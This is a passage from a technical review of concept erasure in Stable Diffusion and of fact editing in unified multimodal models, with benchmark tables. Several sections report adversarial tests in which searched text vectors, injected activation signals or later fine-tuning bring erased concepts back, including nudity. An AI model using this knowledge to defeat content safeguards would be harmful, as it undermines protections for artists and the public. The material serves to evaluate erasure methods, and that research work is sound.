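where $N$ is the matrix that the formula inverts. $M$ depends only on the text vectors, so it is the same for the keys and values in all 16 cross-attention layers. The edited model therefore draws exactly what the old UNet would draw if a single linear map had altered every text vector on its way in. The same is true of TIME when its targets come from a second prompt.

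This holds wherever the model stores the style. Even if the value matrices contained Van Gogh's brushwork, the edit would multiply them by $M$, which loses no information unless $M$ collapses some direction.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a TIME edit with $\lambda = 0.1$ sent the concept $(1,0)$ to $(0.09, 0.91)$ and left its anchor $(0,1)$ in place, so the two outputs are close but distinct. With $\lambda = 0$, both would go to $(0,1)$, and the layer's output would no longer distinguish "Van Gogh" from "painting". An exact edit that also keeps the anchor fixed can therefore remove only one of the 768 directions in which Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors can vary.

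To remove the style altogether, such an edit would have to collapse every direction through which text can evoke it, including the ones that "Starry night painting" uses. Text would also have to be the only thing that can evoke the style, but at every denoising step the UNet also processes the partly formed picture, through convolution and self-attention layers that the edit leaves unchanged. Finally, $p(x)$ would have to fall. With no prompt, the cross-attention layers receive the vectors of the empty prompt, and if the edit preserves their keys and values, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. Changing those keys and values would affect every picture, because classifier-free guidance uses the predictions made without a prompt at each step.

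An edit to the text encoder reaches even less of the model. Farashah and colleagues' formula shows that the image network responds to any given text vectors the same way before and after the edit.

### Other routes to the same object

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artistic styles, and generated more than 100,000 pictures. Four are UCE, RECE, ESD-u and ESD-x, a version of ESD that fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers. The other three make broader changes. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating pictures of the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and subtracts the resulting change from the weights. STEREO trains the model against inputs that still bring the concept back.

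In one test, the unedited model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. In another, a search looked for a text vector that would make the edited model draw the object. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased object, and in the last column how often it recognized concepts that nobody had erased, in per cent:

| Method | Requested by name | Searched text vector | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Other concepts |
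|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the object. But given a suitable text vector, the UCE model drew erased objects almost as reliably as objects it was meant to keep, as expected if $M$ only rearranges the text vectors. The three methods that change only cross-attention left more of the erased concepts in the model than ESD-u, which changes the other layers. ESD-u models still finished about a third of the pictures correctly, so editing the layers that form the image doesn't guarantee removal.

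Both tests give the edited model some information about the object. The search for a text vector uses example pictures, and a picture that the original model has begun may already contain a faint outline of a church, so some of the success could come from the tests themselves. But the same information barely helped the gradient-ascent models. General damage can't fully explain their failure, since they still drew other concepts about half the time.

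Another test used only the object's name as the prompt and added more randomness than usual during denoising. A classifier recognized the erased concept in 21.9% of pictures for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. A standard sampler with moderate randomness had already given 18.3%, 20.6% and 13.8%. These results are the most direct signs of remaining knowledge, but the higher figures from the added-randomness test are somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP scored highest.

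Finally, they looked at what Van Gogh's name produced as each erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, his style degraded steadily towards something similar. With the two ESD methods, the style abruptly disappeared and the name produced a variety of pictures, which fits a prompt that no longer guides the model towards the style.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, although they don't treat the division as absolute. A method can pass one test and fail another. RECE, for example, withstood one kind of adversarial prompt fairly well, with 7.2% recognition, but often finished pictures that the original model had begun. None of the tests measures $p(x)$ directly, which would require counting churches among a very large number of pictures made without a prompt.

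### A signal from the original model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether the UNet could still generate an erased concept. They took a small part of the original model's internal response to the concept, added it to the edited model's activations, and checked whether the concept came back. As a control, they added a random direction built from the same values. They kept the weights and the prompt the same throughout.

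They tested six erasure methods, including UCE, SPEED and MACE, on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough successfully erased examples to test. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random direction and the scores passed a statistical test. They recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 5 of 19 for styles and 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos.

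The main test mostly missed the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but a different signal, the average difference between activations with and without the concept, brought it back. Recovering a concept therefore depends as much on the chosen signal as on the model, so the low figure for styles doesn't mean that the methods erased styles more thoroughly.

The successes should also be discounted somewhat, because Shi and colleagues ran every test under two rules for choosing where to add the signal and counted a recovery under either one. They also reused scenes that had influenced the design, and describe these results as exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 new pictures (15%) from a model after UCE had erased cats, and in none of the 48 controls. The rate for the same combination in the exploratory tests was 76%. Three people judged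 a sample of pictures for this combination, and 10 of 20 showed a cat in the right scene, against 1 of 20 controls. Some detector hits in the wider study were only fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

These tests show that the later layers can still turn a signal from the original model into an image of a cat. This is almost guaranteed for UCE, which leaves most of those layers unchanged. The tests can't show how much information the edited weights still hold, because the signal came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it.

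### Concepts that return during later training

Users often fine-tune a published model on their own pictures. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can weaken or even reverse an erasure when the new training is unrelated to the erased concept. The paper proposes persistence under fine-tuning as a third criterion, alongside erasing the concept and preserving others. In an earlier test, ReFACT's edits also lost some of their effect under fine-tuning.

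This is stronger evidence that the concept remains in the model than a recovery that relies on pictures of the concept. If the model can generate guns again after training on unrelated pictures, that training can't have taught it what guns look like.

To explain the effect, they compared attention heads before and after fine-tuning. Some heads kept nearly the same output directions and strength across several kinds of training. When they fine-tuned models with an erased concept, these stable heads ended up closer to the original model than the other heads did. Their method, SHACE, leaves the stable heads unchanged and erases the concept by changing only the others. Unlike SHACE, which is a training method, a closed-form edit to all 16 cross-attention layers does not treat stable heads differently from the rest.

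Language models pose the same problem. A ROME edit leaves the reverse statement of a fact unchanged, and the alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found may still supply the old answer. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) try to come closer to removal. Their method uses the language model itself to classify whether a text concerns the unwanted concept, and trains low-rank updates that make such text less likely. This targets what the model generates and not just its response to one name, but a low probability of generating a text doesn't prove that the underlying facts are gone.

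### When redirecting the name is enough

Many edits should redirect a prompt without removing the old concept from the model. Someone who updates "the President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden wants that prompt to produce Biden, but the prompt "Donald Trump" should still produce Trump. After an edit that makes roses blue by default, a user should still be able to ask for red ones. In both cases, an edit that destroyed the old concept would score badly on specificity.

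Whether erasure is enough depends on who uses the model and how. If an artist objects that people type her name to get imitations of her work, redirecting the name resolves most of the complaint, at least on a service that accepts only text and runs the model on its own computers. Erasure is a weaker safeguard where users can upload a picture for the model to complete, because the picture can prompt the style without the name. It is weaker still for unsafe content in a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.

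Removing a concept more thoroughly tends to do more damage to other concepts. In Lu and colleagues' tests, recognition of other concepts was 52–60% for the three methods that left the least of the erased concept behind, compared with 70–75% for the rest. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed components from their own training method. With the full method, a classifier recognized the erased concepts in 5.8% of pictures and other concepts from the same domain in 72.9%. Removing the three components they tested lowered the first figure by 1.4 points, to 4.4%, and the second by 12.4 points, to 60.5%.

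### How much of the damage is avoidable?

Some damage to neighbouring concepts comes from removing features they share with the target. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) start from AdaVD, which changes no weights. While the model runs, AdaVD takes each token's value vector in cross-attention and subtracts its component along the target's value vector $t$. For a celebrity, $t$ includes features that all faces share, so other people's faces change too.

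Their method, CARE, chooses a different direction. It records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, puts these $M$ vectors in the rows of a matrix $B$, and subtracts along

$$d = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Bigr)^{-1} t .$$

Suppose the first coordinate stands for "face" and the second for what distinguishes Bruce Lee, so $t = (1,1)$. Suppose also that the kept celebrities use only the first coordinate, and that $\tfrac1M B^\top B$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0. Then $\gamma = 0.2$ gives $d \approx (0.83, 5)$, which points mostly along the distinguishing coordinate. Subtracting the full component along $t$ would change the ordinary face $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$, while subtracting its component along $d$ changes it only to about $(0.97, -0.16)$.

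When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ is parallel to $t$ and the method reduces to AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes perpendicular to all the kept vectors. Upman and colleagues prove that an exactly perpendicular $d$ leaves every combination of those vectors unchanged. SPEED gives a similar guarantee for a weight edit.

They measured both sides of the trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the CLIP score for the erased celebrity, which is about 30 before erasure and should fall, and the FID for a kept celebrity, which is low if the pictures have changed little:

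| Measure | $\gamma = 0.05$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | AdaVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee erased: CLIP score | 29.99 | 30.01 | 17.19 | 17.27 | 17.65 | 18.95 |
| Tom Cruise kept: FID | 4.09 | 4.42 | 6.53 | 7.56 | 10.06 | 11.72 |
| Melania Trump erased: CLIP score | 29.46 | 29.39 | 21.59 | 21.17 | 20.99 | 22.33 |
| Anne Hathaway kept: FID | 4.21 | 4.35 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 5.33 | 6.93 |

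In these results, $\gamma$ looks more like a threshold than the continuous control Upman and colleagues present. Below 0.2, almost nothing is erased. As $\gamma$ rises above 0.2, Bruce Lee's erasure gets slightly weaker and the damage to Tom Cruise grows, so lowering $\gamma$ toward 0.2 improves both. There is more of a trade-off for Melania Trump, where a larger $\gamma$ erases slightly more but usually also disturbs Anne Hathaway slightly more.

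Erasure also depends on which concepts are chosen to be kept. When Upman and colleagues protected people closely related to Bruce Lee, his score fell only to 22.88 and Tom Cruise's FID rose to 9.98. The protected directions probably contained part of what distinguishes Bruce Lee. Erasing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together also left Mickey's score at 22.55. AdaVD lowered it to 19.93 but changed the kept characters more.

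These tests request the target by name, so they don't show how much of the concept remains. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) also measures how well erasure resists other text inputs. Its method, PARSE, searches the text encoder's vocabulary for tokens that steer denoising in the same way as the target. It removes those tokens' value directions, except for any part that the remaining vocabulary uses. It then searches for text vectors that still produce the target and removes their directions too, if they are distinct enough from the protected ones.

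The table shows how often a classifier found the target, in per cent, together with the FID for ordinary MS-COCO captions:

| Method | Van Gogh, by name | Van Gogh, searched vector | FID | Garbage truck, by name | Garbage truck, searched vector | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.0 | 65.5 | 14.23 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 14.23 |
| UCE | 65.0 | 76.6 | 14.56 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 14.58 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 16.9 | 16.25 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 16.42 |
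| PARSE | 0.0 | 6.0 | 14.30 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 14.42 |

After UCE erased garbage trucks, the name never produced one, but a vector found by search did in 92.1% of pictures, so the edit had redirected the name without removing the concept. PARSE closed most of these routes with hardly any change in FID. FID on everyday captions reveals little about close neighbours, but example pictures show that the model could still draw a tow truck. Saha and colleagues also report better preservation on a much wider set of kept concepts, about 40,000 on average. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have only 768 dimensions, so the projection can't protect all of those concepts exactly and still erase something.

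PARSE takes about 11 minutes to erase a concept, after several hours of preparation that later erasures can reuse. It removes more than UCE does, because the edited layers can no longer pass on certain directions, whatever the text. But like UCE, it changes only the values in cross-attention, and the attacks used to test it all work through text. Low scores on those attacks show that text can rarely make the model generate the concept. The UNet's convolution and self-attention weights are unchanged, so it might still complete an image of a garbage truck that another model had begun.

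## Does a fact edited as text also change the pictures?

GPT-2 XL and Stable Diffusion differ in their training, outputs and editing methods, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause. Unified multimodal models allow a more direct test because they use the same language model to answer questions in text and to generate images. Researchers can edit a fact in that language model so that it completes "The color of the apple is" with "blue", then check whether the model also draws blue apples.

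Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, found that editing a fact as text usually doesn't change the pictures. They tried three methods for editing language models on three unified models. With the method that worked best for pictures in each model, the new fact appeared in text 72–76% of the time and in pictures 10–19% of the time.

### One language model, two outputs

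Ovis-U1, BLIP3-o and OmniGen2 each consist of a language model followed by a diffusion transformer. The language model turns a prompt into vectors and passes them to the diffusion transformer to make a picture, so it does the job of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Unlike that encoder, it can also answer questions in text by using the vectors to predict the next word.

| Model | Language model | What the image network receives |
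|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | Qwen3-1.7B | Each text token's vectors from the last two layers, compressed by a matrix |
| BLIP3-o (4B version) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Vectors of 64 learned "query" tokens that follow the prompt |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Each text token's vector from the last layer |

In three unified models, the language model and the image part were trained largely separately. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, froze a finished language model and trained only the image part. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGen2*, kept the language model frozen for most of the training. *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the language model on understanding tasks, then freezing it while training the image part to work with it.

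Each image network therefore has its own weights that could store the colour of apples, and editing the language model doesn't change them. The test is still direct because the text and the picture both depend on the edited layers.

### How UniKE tests an edit

Gao and colleagues built UniKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits. Of these, 964 change an object's colour, material, shape, size or pattern. The other 2,007 change a relation, such as a person's occupation or the location of a building, and come from CounterFact and MQuAKE, two benchmarks for language models. Gao and colleagues left out relations that a picture can't show, such as citizenship. (*Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) uses the name UniKE for an unrelated editing method.)

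In the apple example, the edit changes the completion of "The color of the apple is" from "red" to "blue". The image prompt then asks for an apple without mentioning either colour, so the colour can't come from the prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, grades the picture as pass or fail, given a question about the colour and the criterion that the apple must be blue. Gao and colleagues do not report how often its grades agree with people's.

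Attribute edits have up to four stages of difficulty. For example, one edit changes a peacock's plumage from eyespots to a floral pattern. The first stage is a plain studio shot of the peacock, and the second puts it in a tropical garden. The third stage is a scene with several interacting objects. The fourth is something derived from the edited object, in this case a scarf inspired by the peacock.

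The editors are MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. PMET optimizes attention and MLP outputs together but uses only the MLP part to update the weights. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions in which the keys of existing knowledge have almost no component, much as SPEED does in cross-attention. Gao and colleagues applied all three methods to five MLP layers in each model, layers 4–8 in Ovis-U1 and 6–10 in the other two. They chose these layers based on earlier findings about facts in language models.

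AlphaEdit needed an adjustment in BLIP3-o and OmniGen2, where the full restriction left too little room for edits. If $P$ is the matrix that removes the protected directions, Gao and colleagues replaced it with

$$\tilde P = \alpha P + (1-\alpha) I,$$

with $\alpha = 0.7$ for BLIP3-o and 0.6 for OmniGen2. This matrix scales the protected directions by 0.3 or 0.4 instead of removing them.

### Results in text and in pictures

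The table gives the results for PMET in per cent. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the edited model first writes a description that should include the new fact, then generates the picture from both the image prompt and the description.

| Model | Edits | New fact in text | New fact in picture | New fact in description | New fact in picture after description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
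| Ovis-U1 | Attributes | 55.2 | 8.7 | 44.5 | 27.4 |
| | Relations | 80.3 | 10.2 | 57.9 | 28.8 |
| | All | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3-o | Attributes | 50.9 | 13.4 | 34.3 | 16.2 |
| | Relations | 88.4 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 20.8 |
| | All | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | Attributes | 48.3 | 7.9 | 31.9 | 8.2 |
| | Relations | 89.5 | 13.1 | 61.5 | 19.7 |
| | All | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

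BLIP3-o's 18.5% is the best overall result for pictures without a description. Gao and colleagues contrast it with a text efficacy of about 92%, but that figure covers only relation edits and comes from AlphaEdit on OmniGen2, where 13.2% of the pictures were right. It is fairer to compare the 18.5% with BLIP3-o's own text efficacy of 76.3%.

Relation edits did better than attribute edits in both text and pictures with every editor Gao and colleagues used. Results also depended on how easily a picture can show the fact. In the test with descriptions, occupation was the easiest relation to draw, since a uniform or a tool can show it, while facts about who created something rarely appeared. Among attributes, size was the easiest and shape the hardest.

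Gao and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models pass, so some of the successes may be coincidences, such as a picture of someone at work that happens to show the new occupation. They also don't report how often the models succeed when the prompt asks for a blue apple outright. Orgad and colleagues measured both baselines for TIME, so they could distinguish a failed edit from a picture that the model couldn't draw anyway. UniKE also has no measure of specificity, so it wouldn't detect an edit that turned pears blue too.

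### An edit tied to its own wording

Part of the gap comes from how UniKE tests edits, rather than from the switch to pictures. UniKE counts a text edit as successful if the most likely next token is the first token of the new answer. It tests this with the exact wording of the edit, while the image prompt is always worded differently.

Edits also work less well in text when the prompt is worded differently. For attribute edits, text efficacy dropped by about 70% between the first stage and the second, where the prompt might ask about the feathers of the peacock "in its natural habitat". The main results don't reflect this drop because they seem to cover only the first stage, which is the easiest. Their attribute percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 959, the number of first-stage tests.

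But the fact is often still in the language model. When the edited model wrote a description first, the share of descriptions containing the new attribute was only about a tenth lower in the second stage than in the first, and a quarter lower in the fourth. Some of that decline may be an artefact, because Gao and colleagues divide by the number of first-stage tests and the later stages have fewer. Image accuracy in the same test was 35–40% lower in the later stages.

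### From the language model to the image network

Gao and colleagues also looked for the point at which an edit gets lost. For 100 PMET edits, they gave the edited and the unedited model the same neutral image prompt. If $C$ contains the vectors from the unedited language model and $C'$ those from the edited one, the relative size of the change is

$$r = \frac{\lVert C' - C\rVert_F}{\lVert C\rVert_F}.$$

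They then averaged the vectors that reach the image network and measured how far the edit turned this average, as one minus the cosine of the angle. They did this with and without a description:

| Model | Relative change $r$ | Change in direction, image prompt only | Change in direction, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.527 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

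In Ovis-U1, the edit barely changed the vectors. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the matrix that compresses them from 4,096 coordinates to 1,536. A change in a random direction would keep 37.5% of its squared length on average, and the PMET edits kept 34.8%, so the matrix preserves the edits no better than random changes.

But the matrix compresses the rest of the signal too. The relative change was 0.078 before the matrix and 0.077 after it, although the second figure seems to come from AlphaEdit edits. So the edit was probably already weak when it left the language model, and the compression is unlikely to be the main cause. The diffusion transformer isn't the cause either, since the size of the change stayed nearly constant from block to block.

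BLIP3-o's vectors changed by about half their length, yet fewer than one picture in five was right. A large change therefore isn't enough, because it also has to point in a direction that the image network renders as "blue".

Editing a fact as text may not change the pictures because the editing methods set their new values to change the next word. ReFACT, which does change pictures, instead targets the text encoder's summary of the prompt. The image prompt may also fail to trigger the edited fact. To complete "The color of the apple is", the later layers must retrieve a colour, but "a photo of an apple" doesn't require that step. This explanation follows from how language models recall facts, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

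BLIP3-o's query tokens may help with retrieval, since they come after the prompt and can collect information from it. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* They trained the language model on profiles of invented characters and then decoded the query vectors into words. When the prompt was about one character's favourite fruit, words about the character were most prominent in the middle queries and words for the fruit, strawberries, in the last one. This fits BLIP3-o's lead in UniKE when the models draw without a description.

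### Writing the fact down first

Overall image accuracy rose for every combination of model and editor when the edited model wrote a description first. The gain was 13.3 to 18.6 percentage points in Ovis-U1, 3.4 to 6.4 in OmniGen2 and about one point in BLIP3-o. In the peacock example, Ovis-U1 described flowers, leaves and vines, and the pictures then showed a floral pattern on the bird and on the scarf.

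The method works around the problem by giving the image network the new fact as ordinary text. Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to the description, which causes a larger change in the direction of the average vector. However, any added text would change that vector, and they don't report a control with an irrelevant description. The size of the change also doesn't predict which model draws more accurately, since it was larger in OmniGen2 than in BLIP3-o but OmniGen2's pictures were correct less often.

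The results with descriptions can also be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from difficulty drawing the fact. In Ovis-U1, the new fact was in 53.6% of the descriptions and 28.3% of the pictures, so about half of the written facts became visible. The share was about a third in BLIP3-o and OmniGen2. If the models had drawn every successful text edit at these rates, image accuracy without descriptions would have been about 38% for Ovis-U1, 28% for BLIP3-o and 23% for OmniGen2. The actual figures were 9.7%, 18.5% and 11.4%. On this estimate, difficulty drawing the fact explains most of the gap in BLIP3-o and OmniGen2 and about half of it in Ovis-U1. The estimate is rough because facts that are easy to write down may also be easier to draw.

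### Is it just that blue apples are hard to draw?

Conflict with training images could explain some of the failures, but not all of them. UniKE's edits often contradict many of the images the network was trained on, so its training on red apples could override a weak signal for blue. Niu and colleagues' characters are invented, so no training images contradict their profiles, yet the models still mostly failed to draw them. BLIP3-o succeeded in 16% of the tests, Qwen-Image in 8%, BAGEL in 6% and Janus-Pro in 4%.

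When BAGEL reasoned in text first, its score rose from 6% to 44%. Most of the gain was in going from name to attributes, where it drew the right appearance, fruit or flower 63% of the time. It drew the right character from the attributes only 15% of the time. ROME edits are one-directional in the same way.

The gap also appears with fine-tuning. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BAGEL and OmniGen2 on deliberately wrong labels for pictures, such as "apple" for a banana. The models learned the new labels, but the pictures they generated hardly changed.

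UniKE covers only small open models from 2025, and larger ones may do better. Wang and colleagues also asked unedited models world-knowledge questions that the models could answer in text or with a picture. Ovis-U1 got 87.3% right in text and 43.1% in pictures, and OmniGen2 got 86.2% and 35.5%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got 95.9% and 68.0%, a smaller gap, but outside researchers can't edit its weights.

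Models don't reliably state in text what they learn from pictures, either. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained three models to draw 350 invented things whose captions left out one visible detail, such as the number on a jersey, then asked for that detail in text. The best model, SenseNova-U1, drew the detail correctly 61.1% of the time but gave it correctly in text only 20.0% of the time, compared with an average of about 16% for guessing. When the detail was a number, the model drew it correctly in 88% of pictures but never gave it correctly in text.

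### Choosing the layer and the target

Knowledge can carry over from text to pictures under some conditions. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, gave made-up names to 56 three-dimensional objects and trained BAGEL only to name them in pictures. When they asked BAGEL to draw an object by name, an image-matching model matched 36.0% of the pictures to the right object out of 24, up from 3.9% before training. Training BAGEL directly to draw the objects gave 65.3%.

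They also tried a closed-form change to the activations, with all weights frozen. At the tokens of the made-up name, they took the part of the vector that distinguishes this name from the others and turned it towards the vector that BAGEL computes from pictures of the object. This gave 58.4% at layer 7 of 28 but had no measurable effect from layer 14 on. Training the weights towards the same target gave the best results, about 80%, at layers 10–14, but only 11.5% at layer 27.

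These numbers don't show which layers to edit in UniKE's models. BAGEL's image branch uses the text representations from every layer, so editing a late layer leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Ovis-U1, BLIP3-o and OmniGen2 generate images using only the output of the last layer or two, which an edit at any earlier layer can affect.

The choice of target may matter more in two other models, Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion. Qiu and colleagues found that a target computed from pictures had no effect at any depth in either model. Both models represent images with codes designed to reconstruct pixels, which may not identify the object. The same procedure did change what the models drew when the target was the vector of a real word, such as "elephant".

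An editor for unified models could take its target from the vectors for "a blue apple", as TIME does in Stable Diffusion, but UniKE doesn't include one. Running such an editor in the same layers as MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit would show whether their edits fail in pictures because of the layers or because their targets are chosen only to change the next word.
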